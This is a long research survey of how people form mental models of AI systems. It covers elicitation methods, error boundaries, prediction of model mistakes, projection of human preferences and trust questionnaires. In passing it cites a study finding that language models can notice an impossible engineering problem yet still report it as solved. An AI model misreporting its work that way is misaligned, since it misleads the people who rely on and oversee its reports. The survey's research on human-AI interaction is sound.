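Kulesza and colleagues wrote six such questions about AuPair, their 2012 music recommender. Each described a goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles, and asked which of four actions would best achieve it. Participants also said how many options they could rule out before choosing. The researchers scored each answer +1 if it was right and -1 if it was wrong, then multiplied that by a confidence value from 1 to 4. The six results added up to a score between -24 (completely confident and always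 wrong) and +24 (completely confident and always right).

A person who guesses every answer with the lowest confidence will average -3, because they get one question in four right. A slightly negative score can therefore mean that a user doesn't know how to steer the recommender, while a score near -20 means that they are confident in a wrong idea of how to do it. A designer would give the first user an introduction, but would correct the second user's mistaken idea.

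The 62 participants took the test on the first day and again on the fifth. Those who had received an extra 15-minute lesson on how AuPair works scored higher both times, and the gap was nearly the same when the researchers ignored confidence. Neither group's average changed significantly between the tests, although the researchers had asked everyone to use AuPair for at least two hours.

Kulesza and colleagues measured learning by the change in this score and linked it to success in steering the recommender. However, every test question was about which action suits a goal, and steering a recommender consists largely of choosing such actions. The test and the outcome overlap so much that some association was almost certain. The researchers could have run a stronger test by asking participants how AuPair decides that two artists are similar and checking whether those who knew were better at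 steering it.

In a *prediction test*, the participant sees an input and predicts what the system will do with it. The researcher compares the prediction with what the system does. The method treats a mental model as whatever produces a person's expectations, so the person needs no technical vocabulary. It is also easy to score and to run on hundreds of people.

The score alone doesn't explain the mistakes. Schrills and Franke (2020), in *How to Answer Why*, distinguish three kinds of error with the example of an AI that diagnoses diabetes:

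- The user leaves out something that matters, such as the time of day, which the AI takes into account because meals change blood sugar.
- The user includes something that the AI ignores.
- The user has the right elements but connects them wrongly, for instance by assuming that the AI interprets blood glucose differently in diabetics when its training data contained too few diabetics for that.

All three can produce the same wrong prediction, but they call for different explanations.

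Schrills and Franke propose a test that separates them. Researchers build a mock AI with rules they know, and show participants a series of patients with the AI's classification of each. Participants then reconstruct the rules by choosing from lists. For example, the AI might be more likely to classify a patient as diabetic if the patient's blood glucose is above a certain level and the patient is tired. The researchers count the correct elements, missing elements and correct connections in each reconstruction.

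They proposed this procedure without testing it. The lists could be a problem because they show participants which factors the AI might use. Nobody can write down the full rules of a large language model to use as an answer key. Schrills and Franke point out that researchers can still compare people's answers before and after an explanation, which shows what the explanation changed but not whether the answers became more accurate.

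### Drawings, card sorts and written instructions

Researchers can also ask participants to make something, such as a drawing. A participant might sketch what happens after they press "send" and then explain the sketch. Coders list the parts of the drawing and the arrows between them. *Hey Alexa, Where Are You?* (2022), which Sanchez and colleagues cite as an example, used drawings to study how people picture the environments around voice assistants.

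Drawings represent a mental model as a layout of connected parts, so they work well for showing where people think their data goes. They are a poor way to show beliefs about anything without a place or a shape, such as how often the system is wrong. People also draw stock images. A brain in the middle of the page may mean that the participant thinks the system has thoughts, or the participant may just be using a common symbol for AI.

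In a card sort, participants group cards that name a system's functions. *How Drivers Categorize ADAS Functions* (2020) studied how drivers group the functions of driver-assistance systems. The usual analysis scores each pair of cards by the share of people who put them in the same pile. If 24 of 30 drivers put lane keeping with automatic braking, the pair scores 0.8. Researchers can then build clusters from these scores. This method assumes that a mental model is a set of categories. The researcher learns that drivers link two functions but not how they link them, and drivers can't reveal a belief about a function that has no card.

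Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, used a more natural artefact, the instructions people write when they delegate work. They recruited 16 software engineers, researchers and designers from their own institution, all with long experience of AI tools. Each chose a project that would take a few months, such as planning a home renovation or building a script-writing assistant. Participants spent 20 minutes describing the project for a new human colleague and 20 minutes for an AI, in varying order, and then explained their choices in an interview. The researchers described the AI as competent and powered by the latest models, then Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5. Newer models have since replaced all three.

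Participants wrote instructions averaging 346 words for the AI and 175 for the human. They gave the human a goal, reasons to care about it and open questions, while they gave the AI templates, approved sources and points at which it had to stop and ask. One participant told the AI to report every day because he assumed it would otherwise "steamroll right ahead".

Two of the researchers coded the recordings and transcripts separately, settled their differences by discussion and grouped the results into four contrasts:

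- *Judgement*: the AI follows the letter of an instruction, while a colleague works out what the writer really wants.
- *Drive*: the AI keeps going unless something stops it, while a colleague needs motivation.
- *Knowledge*: the AI knows a vast amount but may apply it wrongly, while a colleague has expertise that somebody checked when hiring them.
- *Capacity*: the AI's attention is almost free, while a colleague's is scarce.

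The interviews were essential because the documents alone are ambiguous. Long instructions could mean that the writer thinks the AI needs everything spelled out, or that the AI won't mind reading it all, and participants held both beliefs. Their belief that AI is almost free probably comes partly from where they work, since, as Petridis and colleagues acknowledge, a large company hides the cost of computing from its staff. The design may also have exaggerated the contrasts, because having to write the same brief for a human and an AI within an hour could encourage participants to look for ways to make the two different.

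Nobody had an AI carry out the instructions, so the study shows what these experienced users expected of AI systems, but not whether they were right.

### One belief, three methods

The .gitignore misconception that Sanchez and colleagues describe shows what each method can add. A programmer keeps a database password in passwords.txt and lists the file in .gitignore so that Git, the version-control software, ignores it. The programmer believes that this also stops a coding agent from reading the file. This example assumes that the agent skips ignored files when it searches the project but can open any file by name. Coding agents may differ in this, so researchers would have to check the version they were studying.

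In an interview, the researcher asks what the agent can see. The programmer says, "Everything except what I've told it to ignore," and adds that passwords.txt has never appeared in the team's shared code. This reveals the belief and its source, a correct idea about Git that the programmer has applied to the agent. The belief will stay hidden if the researcher never brings up files, but asking outright whether the agent can read ignored files may make the programmer start to doubt it.

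In a drawing task, the researcher asks the programmer to draw where the files go while the agent works. The programmer draws a laptop with the agent inside it and a wall around passwords.txt. No arrow leaves the laptop. The programmer may have left the arrow out by accident, so the researcher asks about it and learns that the programmer thinks the agent runs entirely on the laptop. Explaining .gitignore might not be enough to persuade the programmer to move the password, because they would still think that nothing leaves the laptop.

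In a prediction test, the programmer reads short tasks, such as repairing a failed database login, and says whether the agent might open a particular file. The researcher wants to distinguish the belief about .gitignore from another the programmer might hold, that the agent's makers have taught it to avoid passwords. The table shows the answers someone with each belief would give.

| File | Listed in .gitignore? | "It can't read ignored files" | "It stays away from passwords" |
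|---|---|---|---|
| passwords.txt | Yes | Won't open | Won't open |
| passwords.txt | No | Might open | Won't open |
| notes.txt | Yes | Won't open | Might open |
| notes.txt | No | Might open | Might open |

A test that used only the ignored password file couldn't distinguish the two beliefs, because both lead to the same answer. A person's answers about the unlisted password file and the ignored notes show which belief they hold. If the test includes four versions of each, a person who answers at random has a 1 in 256 chance of matching the .gitignore belief on all eight.

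The prediction test can show how common the belief is among 500 programmers, but not where they got it. Its wording must also distinguish between believing that the agent usually won't open the ignored file and believing that it can't. If the agent opens the file in 2 runs out of 20, programmers who believe it can't are wrong and may expose a password, yet their predictions will be right 90% of the time. A researcher who scores answers against the agent's usual behaviour will therefore mark this dangerous belief as mostly correct.

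A sensible approach is to start with a dozen interviews and drawings to find out which beliefs users hold, and then base the prediction test on those beliefs.

### How researchers choose a method

In the systematic review *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026) examined 88 studies that elicited people's mental models of AI systems. They found that the choice of method depended more on the type of system and the habits of each research community than on theory, especially for predictive and explainable AI and for autonomous or driver-assist vehicles. If one community relies on interviews and another on tests, they may report different findings about users simply because they measured different things.

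The review found that elicitation has two main goals. Some studies evaluate a specific system, as Tullio and colleagues did with their door displays. Others probe what people believe about a whole class of systems, as Petridis and colleagues did when they asked for instructions to an unnamed AI. Designers can't use results of the second kind to determine whether users understand a particular product.

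Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy also found that the usual distinction between functional and structural models is incomplete. Some methods presuppose that people understand AI by analogy ("it's like a search engine") or in human terms ("it's like an eager intern"). A scoring sheet that lists only components and behaviours would miss the intern comparison. Yet someone who thinks of the system this way might expect it to ask when it is unsure, for example, and some of these expectations could be badly wrong. The review ends with nine practical guidelines, which the authors hope will help researchers choose methods more deliberately and produce results that are easier to compare.

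Another review, *Exploring users' mental models of conversational agents* (Cena and Grasso, 2025), covered 48 studies of chatbots and voice assistants from 2000 to 2023. It found similarly inconsistent methods and no standard way to evaluate users' mental models.

### What people say and what they do

People don't always act on the beliefs they report. In the interviews about news covered by CNTI's *Chatbot Experience*, people expressed concern about privacy and surveillance, but their behaviour did not strongly reflect it. In the study by Brachman and colleagues, 16 of the 24 participants wanted more detail about the chatbot's reasoning, but only 11 of those 16 opened the details it provided. *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) found that the way people describe their relationship with a chatbot often differs from how they behave towards it in conversation.

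Some researchers treat behaviour as evidence of a mental model. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* argues that records of how people play a game reveal beliefs that the players would not consciously report. But behaviour has other causes. Researchers can't tell from a log file whether a programmer who left a password in a project believed that the agent couldn't read it, forgot that it was there, or planned to change it the next day.

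Asking users what they believe and also observing how they use the system works better than doing either alone. *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction* (2024) describes an experiment in which people answered questions about their mental models before and after using a task-oriented dialogue system. These mental models significantly affected how people interacted with the system. When the system adapted to users' expectations, they rated it as more usable than versions that did not adapt, and more of the dialogues succeeded. This is decent evidence that the answers reflected users' actual expectations, since unrelated answers should not have predicted their behavior.

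### Does asking create the belief?

Interviews may create the beliefs they are meant to uncover. A programmer who has never wondered what an agent can read will still answer when asked about it, if only to avoid an awkward silence, and may go on believing that answer.

What people say about AI changes easily. Allison Chen and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 470 and 604 people and found that a short video changed which mental capacities they attributed to language models. In *Mental Models of Autonomy*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) had 2,702 people read descriptions of an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Describing the AI as sentient led people to attribute more of a mind to it and show it more moral consideration than describing it as autonomous did. Autonomy made it seem more threatening. An interviewer's questions could have similar effects.

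Tullio's office workers kept their broad beliefs for six weeks, which suggests that they didn't invent them during the interviews, since invented answers ought to be less stable. This evidence isn't conclusive, because people like to agree with what they told the interviewer last time. A better reply to the concern about invented answers is that people also invent them when they use a system. When an agent asks for permission to open a file, the programmer has to work out on the spot what that means, and will draw on the same background knowledge as in the interview.

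Researchers can also test whether interviewing users about an AI system changes how they behave. They could recruit 200 programmers, interview a random half about the agent, and then give everyone a coding task in a project that contains a password. If 60 of the 100 interviewed programmers move the password first and only 40 of the others do, the estimated effect of the interview is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 34. If the two groups behave alike, the interview probably had no large effect, though a study of this size could miss a difference of 10 points. This test would answer the sceptic more directly than most other checks, and it would cost little more than the interviews.

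A related criticism concerns who interprets the answers. Schulz argues in *From Mental Models* that developers ultimately decide what the users' models are. A coding scheme that starts from a list of the system's components has this problem, because it treats everything else the user says as error or noise. Researchers can reduce the problem by showing participants the finished account of their beliefs and letting them correct it. Someone who knows the system still has to check those beliefs against it, because a programmer can confirm that they expect the agent to read the file without knowing whether it will.

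### Mental models and folk theories

Another objection is that "mental model" is a technical name for what can more plainly be called a *folk theory*, an informal explanation that ordinary people give for how something works. *Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) used focus groups to study laypeople's folk theories of chatbots such as ChatGPT. Much of what people say in such groups could appear unchanged in a paper on mental models. Sanchez and colleagues list the difference between the two terms as an open question for their workshop.

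A folk theory is typically an explanation that many people share about a whole class of systems, such as "AI tools respect your privacy settings", while a mental model belongs to one person, who uses it to predict what a system will do. The programmer might conclude from that folk theory that this agent won't open passwords.txt. But they might repeat the theory in a focus group and still move the password before starting the agent, in which case the theory has little influence on what they expect.

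Focus groups are a good way to collect explanations that circulate among users, but participants influence one another, so the transcript is weak evidence of what any one of them would predict alone. Many studies of "mental models" of AI in general record only what people say about it. Their findings are better called "folk theories" unless the researchers also show that people use these ideas to predict what a system will do.

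## How well can people predict what an AI system will get right?

Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache doesn't need to know how it works, but they do need some idea of when it is likely to be wrong. Researchers study how well people judge this using prediction tests and games in which participants win or lose money depending on whether they trusted the AI in the right cases. They learn slowly from experience, and they start with expectations that fit humans better than AI systems.

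### The error boundary

A system's *error boundary* separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a function that assigns "true" or "false" to each case, depending on whether the system's answer is correct. It differs from the decision boundary, which separates cases by the answer the system gives. Suppose a hospital's software predicts which patients will soon be readmitted. Its decision boundary separates the patients it flags from the rest. Its error boundary might be "wrong for young patients with low blood pressure, right for everyone else". A doctor who knows this can overrule the software for those patients and accept its advice for others.

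Bansal and colleagues expected people to learn a boundary more easily if it is *parsimonious*, meaning that a few conditions describe it, and not *stochastic*, meaning that the system always errs on one side of the boundary and never on the other. They tested this with a game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. Objects of different shapes, colours and sizes pass along an assembly line, and an AI called Marvin says whether each one is defective. The worker can either accept Marvin's answer, which earns 4 cents if it is right and costs 16 cents if it is wrong, or press a button that computes the correct answer and earns nothing. Accepting therefore makes money on average only if Marvin is right more than 80% of the time on that sort of object. The researchers decided at random which objects were defective, so workers could learn only when Marvin made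 mistakes.

Marvin was wrong about all small circles, but one worker took several mistakes to learn this. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker began to override Marvin on small red circles. The worker then lost money on small blue circles and learned about them separately, and began to treat all small circles alike only after another mistake with a red one.

Workers earned more when a single pair of conditions described Marvin's errors ("red and square") than when it took two pairs ("red and square, or small and circle"). They earned less as the number of visible features grew. Workers still improved with practice when the errors were partly random, with Marvin erring on 70% or 85% of the objects that met the conditions and never on other objects. But when Marvin erred on 85% of the objects that met the conditions and 15% of those that didn't, the share of workers choosing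 the better action stayed close to half.

That last result may understate how much people learned. Outside the region, accepting Marvin's answer earned an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents when the boundary was clean, so a cautious worker lost little by pressing the button every time. On the other hand, the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless players. This would also have removed honest ones who never worked out the pattern, making the workers as a group look better at learning it.

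### When a more accurate update hurts

People who have learned an error boundary will keep using it after the system changes. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), by largely the same researchers, found that updating to a more accurate model can therefore make a team perform worse. They measured an update's *backward compatibility* as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right.

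Marvin's prices show how this can happen. In a hypothetical set of 100 objects, 10 are small circles and 5 are large squares, and a worker has learned to override Marvin only on small circles.

| Version | Accuracy | Backward compatibility | Worker's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old: wrong on all 10 small circles | 90% | – | $3.60 |
| Update A: wrong on 5 of the small circles | 95% | 100% | $3.60 |
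| Update B: wrong on the 5 large squares | 95% | 94% | $2.60 |

Both updates halve Marvin's errors, but update B costs the worker a dollar. The loss can be temporary, because a worker who learns the new pattern of errors can earn $3.80 with update B. With update A, they earn $3.60 unless they can tell which small circles Marvin still gets wrong. An incompatible update can therefore be the better choice if people learn quickly and early mistakes do little harm. Chatbot users may not realise that the model has changed and that they have something to relearn.

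Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers penalise new errors during training and sometimes accept a slightly less accurate model whose mistakes are easier for people to learn.

### Measuring expectations with item response theory

Few real tasks have errors as tidy as Marvin's. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, used trivia questions instead, and analysed people's guesses with *item response theory*. This method comes from psychology and education, and explains a test score by the ability of the person and the difficulty of the questions:

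*x* = *f*(*a* − *d*)

Here *x* is the number of questions someone gets right in a set, *a* is their ability and *d* is the difficulty of the set. The function *f* turns the difference between ability and difficulty into a score, with some random noise. If *f* follows the logistic curve common in educational testing, a person whose ability equals the difficulty gets half the questions right, or 6 out of 12. A person whose ability is one unit higher gets 73% right, or about 9. Nobody can observe ability or difficulty directly, so researchers estimate both from many people's scores on the same sets.

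Kelly and colleagues applied the formula to guesses as well as scores. If a participant guesses that an AI got 10 out of 12, the guess reflects how capable they think the AI is, minus how difficult they think the set was for it. With enough guesses, the researchers can estimate both.

In January 2023, 203 US workers on Mechanical Turk each answered 16 sets of 12 multiple-choice questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set they estimated their own score and that of a partner, which was either "an AI system" or another person. Two thirds then saw both true scores, while the rest got no feedback. The AI's answers came from variants of UnifiedQA and Zero-shot-CoT, language model systems far weaker than today's. The researchers selected them so that the AI's accuracy on each topic roughly matched that of the human partners. They report three main findings:

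- People expected the AI to do much better than they did. Without feedback, they rated it 3.0 points above themselves on average, compared with 0.8 points for another person. After 16 rounds of feedback, they still rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 points above equally accurate people.
- People expected the AI to be more evenly good than a person. They did notice differences between topics, but they assumed that an AI that was strong in one topic would be strong in the others, more than they assumed this of people.
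- People's mental models stayed incomplete. Their estimates changed over the first four to six sets and then moved little, without reaching the AI's true score on each topic.

The second finding calls for caution because the "AI system" was a combination of models, which the researchers picked separately for each topic to match human scores. This gave the combination a human pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Participants who expected an AI's performance to vary less across topics than a person's were wrong about this combination, but might have been right about a real system. The first finding is probably out of date. One question was which country has Damascus as its capital, and a chatbot in 2026 will rarely miss questions like that, so expecting it to beat you by three points could now be quite accurate. The third finding is more likely to still apply, since it is about how people learn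 from feedback.

### The human generalization function

Kelly's participants kept seeing the same four topics, but users often have to guess how an AI will do on tasks they haven't seen it do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make such guesses. Their *human generalization function* gives a person's belief that a model will answer question *x* correctly after the person has seen its answer to another question, *x′*.

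These beliefs matter because they affect what people use a model for. A benchmark averages a model's results over a fixed list of questions, but in use people choose the questions, and their choices depend on the model. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that are both perfect at arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users notice the first model's limits and give it only arithmetic, so it is right 100% of the time. They see the second solve a hard calculus problem and trust it with all mathematics. If they divide their questions equally among arithmetic and the two kinds of calculus, it is right only 67% of the time, although it can do everything the first model can.

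The paper proves that such a reversal is always possible when one model correctly answers every question another does and more, as long as neither gets everything right or everything wrong. Whether it happens in practice depends on how people generalise, so the researchers surveyed people. Each respondent estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) and BIG-Bench Hard (tasks designed to be difficult for language models).

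Most random pairs of questions changed nobody's estimate, because people can't judge arithmetic ability from an answer about a sitcom. The researchers therefore collected the data in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and they used more of those pairs in the next stage. They collected 18,972 examples in total.

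BERT could predict people's reactions fairly well. Given one pair of questions that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a formula that used only whether the first answer was right. GPT-4, prompted with ten examples, was correct 64% of the time. BERT also predicted that people would revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

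To compare eight language models, Vafa and colleagues used BERT's predictions in place of people's beliefs. They scored each model on how well those beliefs matched its performance:

score = *yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

Here *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not, *b* is the predicted belief that it will be correct, and *α* sets how much wrong answers count. An *α* of 1 represents someone who uses a model whenever they think it is more than 50% likely to be right, and an *α* of 99 represents someone who requires 99%. At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models (0.569). At 99% it had the worst (0.379), and Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, had the best (0.392). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

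This result suggests only that GPT-4's mistakes were no easier to foresee than those of Alpaca, a far weaker model. The researchers divide each score by the highest value it could take, so a model gets no credit for making fewer mistakes. With *α* at 99, nearly all the weight falls on the questions a model got wrong, and the score is roughly people's average doubt about those questions. The figures therefore mean that, on the questions each model got wrong, people would give GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right and Alpaca about 61%. A hospital could still see fewer errors with GPT-4, because it gets fewer questions wrong. The people in the study also made no decisions about where to use GPT-4.

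### Projecting human difficulty

One explanation for bad predictions is that people assume the tasks they find hard are also hard for AI. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) summarises work by Dreyfuss and Raux that tested this idea and found that people apply a human notion of difficulty to language models even though it doesn't fit them. In terms of the formula above, people learn the AI's ability but reuse human difficulties. Somebody who watches a chatbot solve a hard geometry problem will assume that it can count the letters in a word. People make the same mistake when an AI fails. According to *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), Raux and Dreyfuss found that people lower their estimate of an AI's accuracy more after an error on an easy task than after one on a hard task.

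Kelly and colleagues tested whether participants' guesses about a partner drew on how difficult they had found the questions themselves. A statistical model that reused the participant's own difficulties best predicted guesses about human partners, but a model with separate difficulties did slightly better for AI partners. Perhaps people judge AI by a general idea of what humans find hard rather than by how hard they just found the questions.

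How hard people find a question can also be a useful guide to whether a model will get it right. *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, includes questions about which objects are closer and questions about which objects lie within a certain distance. People's accuracy fell from 87% on the first kind to 71% on the second. GPT-6 Astra's fell from 94% to 86%, and Claude Fable 5.1's from 90% to 81%. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough. Still, someone who expected the models' accuracy to match people's would have correctly guessed which kind was harder for the models, but overestimated the drop.

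### Projecting one's own preferences

Many decisions that people hand to AI have no correct answer, so users need to predict whether the AI will choose as they would want. In January 2025, He and colleagues asked 300 Americans to make nine economic choices, such as how many of 100 tokens to give a stranger. Participants then predicted the average choice of a chatbot (GPT-4o) instructed to act for a human user, and earned a bonus if they were within 10%.

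Participants gave away 27 tokens on average and predicted that the chatbot would give away 32, but it gave away 49. In a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, 57% of participants cooperated. They predicted that the chatbot would cooperate 51% of the time, but it cooperated 10% of the time. In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. He and colleagues call this *anthropomorphic projection*.

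They also found *self-projection*, in which each person's prediction leans towards their own choice. Their model combines the two:

predicted AI choice = *ρ* × own choice + (1 − *ρ*) × average human choice + *r* × (actual AI choice − average human choice)

Someone who predicts perfectly has *ρ* = 0 and *r* = 1. For the gift of 100 tokens, the estimates were about 0.35 for *ρ* and 0.20 for *r*. A person who would give 47 tokens therefore expects GPT-4o to give about 39, and a person who would give 7 expects about 25. GPT-4o had no information about either person and would have given 49 in both cases.

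Participants who had been generous earlier also predicted larger gifts from 200 tokens, a choice they had never made themselves, so they weren't just repeating their earlier answers. People with more experience of AI showed about as much self-projection as others. When the researchers asked 300 new people to predict what other humans would choose, self-projection was similar in size but the predictions were considerably more accurate on average, so self-projection seems to cause less error when the other party really is like us.

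He and colleagues argue that both kinds of projection lead people to delegate too much. Their theory also implies that making an AI better aligned with its users can harm them. A user may sensibly avoid delegating to a badly biased system, then overestimate how much it has improved and delegate decisions they should still make themselves. The experiment didn't test this. Self-projection would also not always be a mistake with newer assistants that remember their users, since an assistant that has learned a user's tastes should choose somewhat as that user would.

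### Reading speed as confidence

People also use an AI's behavior to judge how confident it is. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming had participants watch humans or AI systems make decisions and rate how confident each one was. HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* reports that participants attributed more confidence to agents that answered quickly, whether human or AI, even when speed did not indicate confidence.

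When a person answers quickly, the question was often easy. A chatbot's speed also depends on how busy the servers are, which model the provider has assigned to the question, and how long the user has told it to reason. Someone who switches to a faster model may therefore become more confident in worse answers.

### What people learn from watching errors

Two studies from 2026 examined how people respond after seeing an AI make mistakes. Anthis and colleagues tested whether errors on easy tasks put people off more than errors on hard ones. Their 577 US participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. They were randomly assigned to see it fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. A price was drawn at random, and participants paid it only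 if they had bid at least that much, so it was in their interest to bid what the chance was worth to them.

Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Participants bid an average of 23 cents after seeing errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after seeing errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.16).

Bids fell by only about a fifth between one error and five, which is surprisingly little. Someone who expected the tool to keep its success rate, and who didn't mind risk, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents, a drop of almost half. Participants had to write their own prompts, so they may have expected to do worse than the demonstration. That could explain why bids were low overall, but not why they fell so little.

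People may have noticed the pattern despite the null result on difficulty. The researchers compared bids averaged over new diagrams of varying difficulty. A participant who had learned that the tool fails on simple diagrams might bid less for those and more for complex ones, which would leave the average almost unchanged. The study was also designed to detect differences of about 5 cents and could have missed one of 2 cents. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less after five errors on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones.

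Anthis and colleagues suggest that people don't mind error patterns that differ from those of humans, as long as the patterns are clear. For example, calculators are superhuman at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation, and this doesn't confuse people. The idea fits the Marvin results, though the diagram study didn't vary how clear the pattern was.

In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) examined a task where errors are harder to define, because a translation can be slightly wrong in many ways. They gave 45 people 16 short passages of spoken French with English translations by Whisper, OpenAI's speech model from 2022. For each sentence, participants either accepted the translation or gave up points for a professional one. A separate AI model then used the final text to answer a question about the passage, and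 participants scored points if the answer was right. This made them look for errors that would affect the answer and ignore the rest.

Participants with intermediate or fluent French improved with practice, but those with only basic French did not, and bought more and more unnecessary translations. Participants learned most easily from incomplete or unnatural English and from unclear audio. They found it hardest to learn that Whisper did worse on sport than on science.

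The study also compared two kinds of help:

| Help | Average final score | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 64.6% |
| Transcript of the French | 49.8 | 68.0% |
| Highlighted errors | 38.5 | 70.0% |

Highlighting produced the most correct answers but the lowest score, because participants gave up points to replace almost anything highlighted. The transcript seemed to help people understand where errors came from. Only 15 participants received each kind of help, though, and fluent speakers scored lower with the transcript than with no help.

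The link with language skill is more convincing, but the researchers sorted people into skill groups partly by how well they judged other translations, so some connection was almost guaranteed. Of the 16 passages, 11 contained an error serious enough to cause a wrong answer. Users of a better translator would see far fewer errors and have less to learn from. This kind of practice didn't help people with little or no French, which is worrying because they need translation most.

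### Misconceptions about language models

Mistaken predictions can also come from a wrong general idea of what a language model is. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) argues that popular slogans each exaggerate something true. The last column of the table below gives a mistaken prediction that each slogan could lead to.

| Misconception | What is true | Mistaken prediction |
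|---|---|---|
| It is just autocomplete | Base models learn by predicting the next piece of text | It can't do a task that the full product handles with tools |
| It gives the average of the internet | Training fits it to an enormous body of text | Its writing will be bland whatever the prompt |
| It only copies its training data | It sometimes repeats text word for word | It will fail at anything new |
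| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | The model itself stays fixed during use, but the product may store chats | It has learned from my correction, or what I typed is gone |
| Safety training is a removable filter | Developers add it after the main training, but it changes the same model | Removing it would leave its abilities unchanged |
| It thinks like a human, or understands nothing | It can do many tasks without a humanlike mind | It will have human common sense, or it will fail at anything that needs reasoning |

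Lin traces these errors to four distinctions that people overlook: between the basic model and the finished product, between the range of answers a model could give and the single answer a user sees, between different kinds of memory, and between being good at a task and being an agent with goals. Someone who overlooks the second distinction may get one good answer and conclude that the model "can do it", when another attempt would have failed.

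Lin analyzed ideas in circulation but didn't measure how many users hold them or whether correcting them improves predictions. Researchers could easily test the effect of correction by teaching one group the distinction between a model and a product, then checking whether that group predicts which tasks a chatbot will complete better than an untaught group does.

### Do better models make prediction easier?

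Better models are in one sense easier to predict. If a model is right 97% of the time, someone who always expects the right answer will also be correct 97% of the time, but they won't foresee any of the errors. They will also be slow to learn from experience when to expect errors, because they will see so few. If a model errs at random 3% of the time, 54% of people who try it on 20 tasks will see no errors, compared with fewer than one in a thousand if it errs 30% of the time.

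It is less clear that stronger models' remaining errors are more random. *EarthRecord* (2026), a benchmark on changes in land seen by satellite, ran each model three times on 226 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 was right every time on 193, wrong every time on 20, and inconsistent on 13. GPT-6 Luna was right every time on 42, wrong every time on 84, and inconsistent on 100. Among the questions each model didn't always get right, the share with inconsistent results was 39% for Opus, 54% for Luna, 65% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 26% for GPT-6.1 Sol, which shows no clear trend with ability. Users could still learn which types of question tend to produce inconsistent results, since the six leading models were inconsistent on 13.7% of mapping questions but only 4.6% of questions computed from recorded variables.

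Models with similar scores on a single run can also differ in how predictable they are. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) found no clear difference between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol on a first run. Across three runs, however, Astra solved all 25 problems in one set every time, while Sol solved only 16 of them every time.

The rare errors matter more when each one costs more. At Marvin's prices, a person who accepts every answer from a system that is right 97% of the time earns 3.4 cents per object. Knowing exactly when the system errs would add only about half a cent. If each wrong answer cost $4 instead of 16 cents, accepting every answer would lose about 8 cents per object, and a person who couldn't foresee the errors would do better not to use the system.

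Better models therefore probably make prediction easier for everyday tasks and harder where a rare mistake is serious. The evidence is indirect, because the user experiments used older or artificial systems and none tested whether people can foresee the errors of a leading 2026 model. Asking the same question several times would only partly help. It could have alerted a user to the 13 questions on which Opus was inconsistent, but on the other 20 Opus might have given the same wrong answer three times.

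## How are trust and reliance measured, and do the measures agree?

Someone who can predict a chatbot's mistakes may still follow its advice too often, perhaps because they are in a hurry. Researchers therefore measure trust and reliance separately from people's beliefs about the system. They mostly measure trust with questionnaires, and reliance by recording what people do with the system's output. The two kinds of measure often disagree. Neither a trust score nor the number of times people follow the AI's advice shows whether they follow it in the right cases.

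### Trust questionnaires

The questionnaire that researchers use most often for trust in AI dates from 2000, when Jian, Bisantz and Drury published it to measure trust in automation. It has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, for instance that the system is deceptive. Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. Many researchers therefore reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 6 becomes a 2, and average all 12 ratings into a single score.

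A single score can hide the difference between mixed opinions and no opinion. A patient might think a medical chatbot gives excellent answers but suspect its owner of selling patients' data, and so rate all 12 statements 6. Reverse-scoring five of them turns those 6s into 2s, so the score is (7 × 6 + 5 × 2) / 12 = 4.3, close to the 4.0 of somebody with no opinion who marks the middle of every scale.

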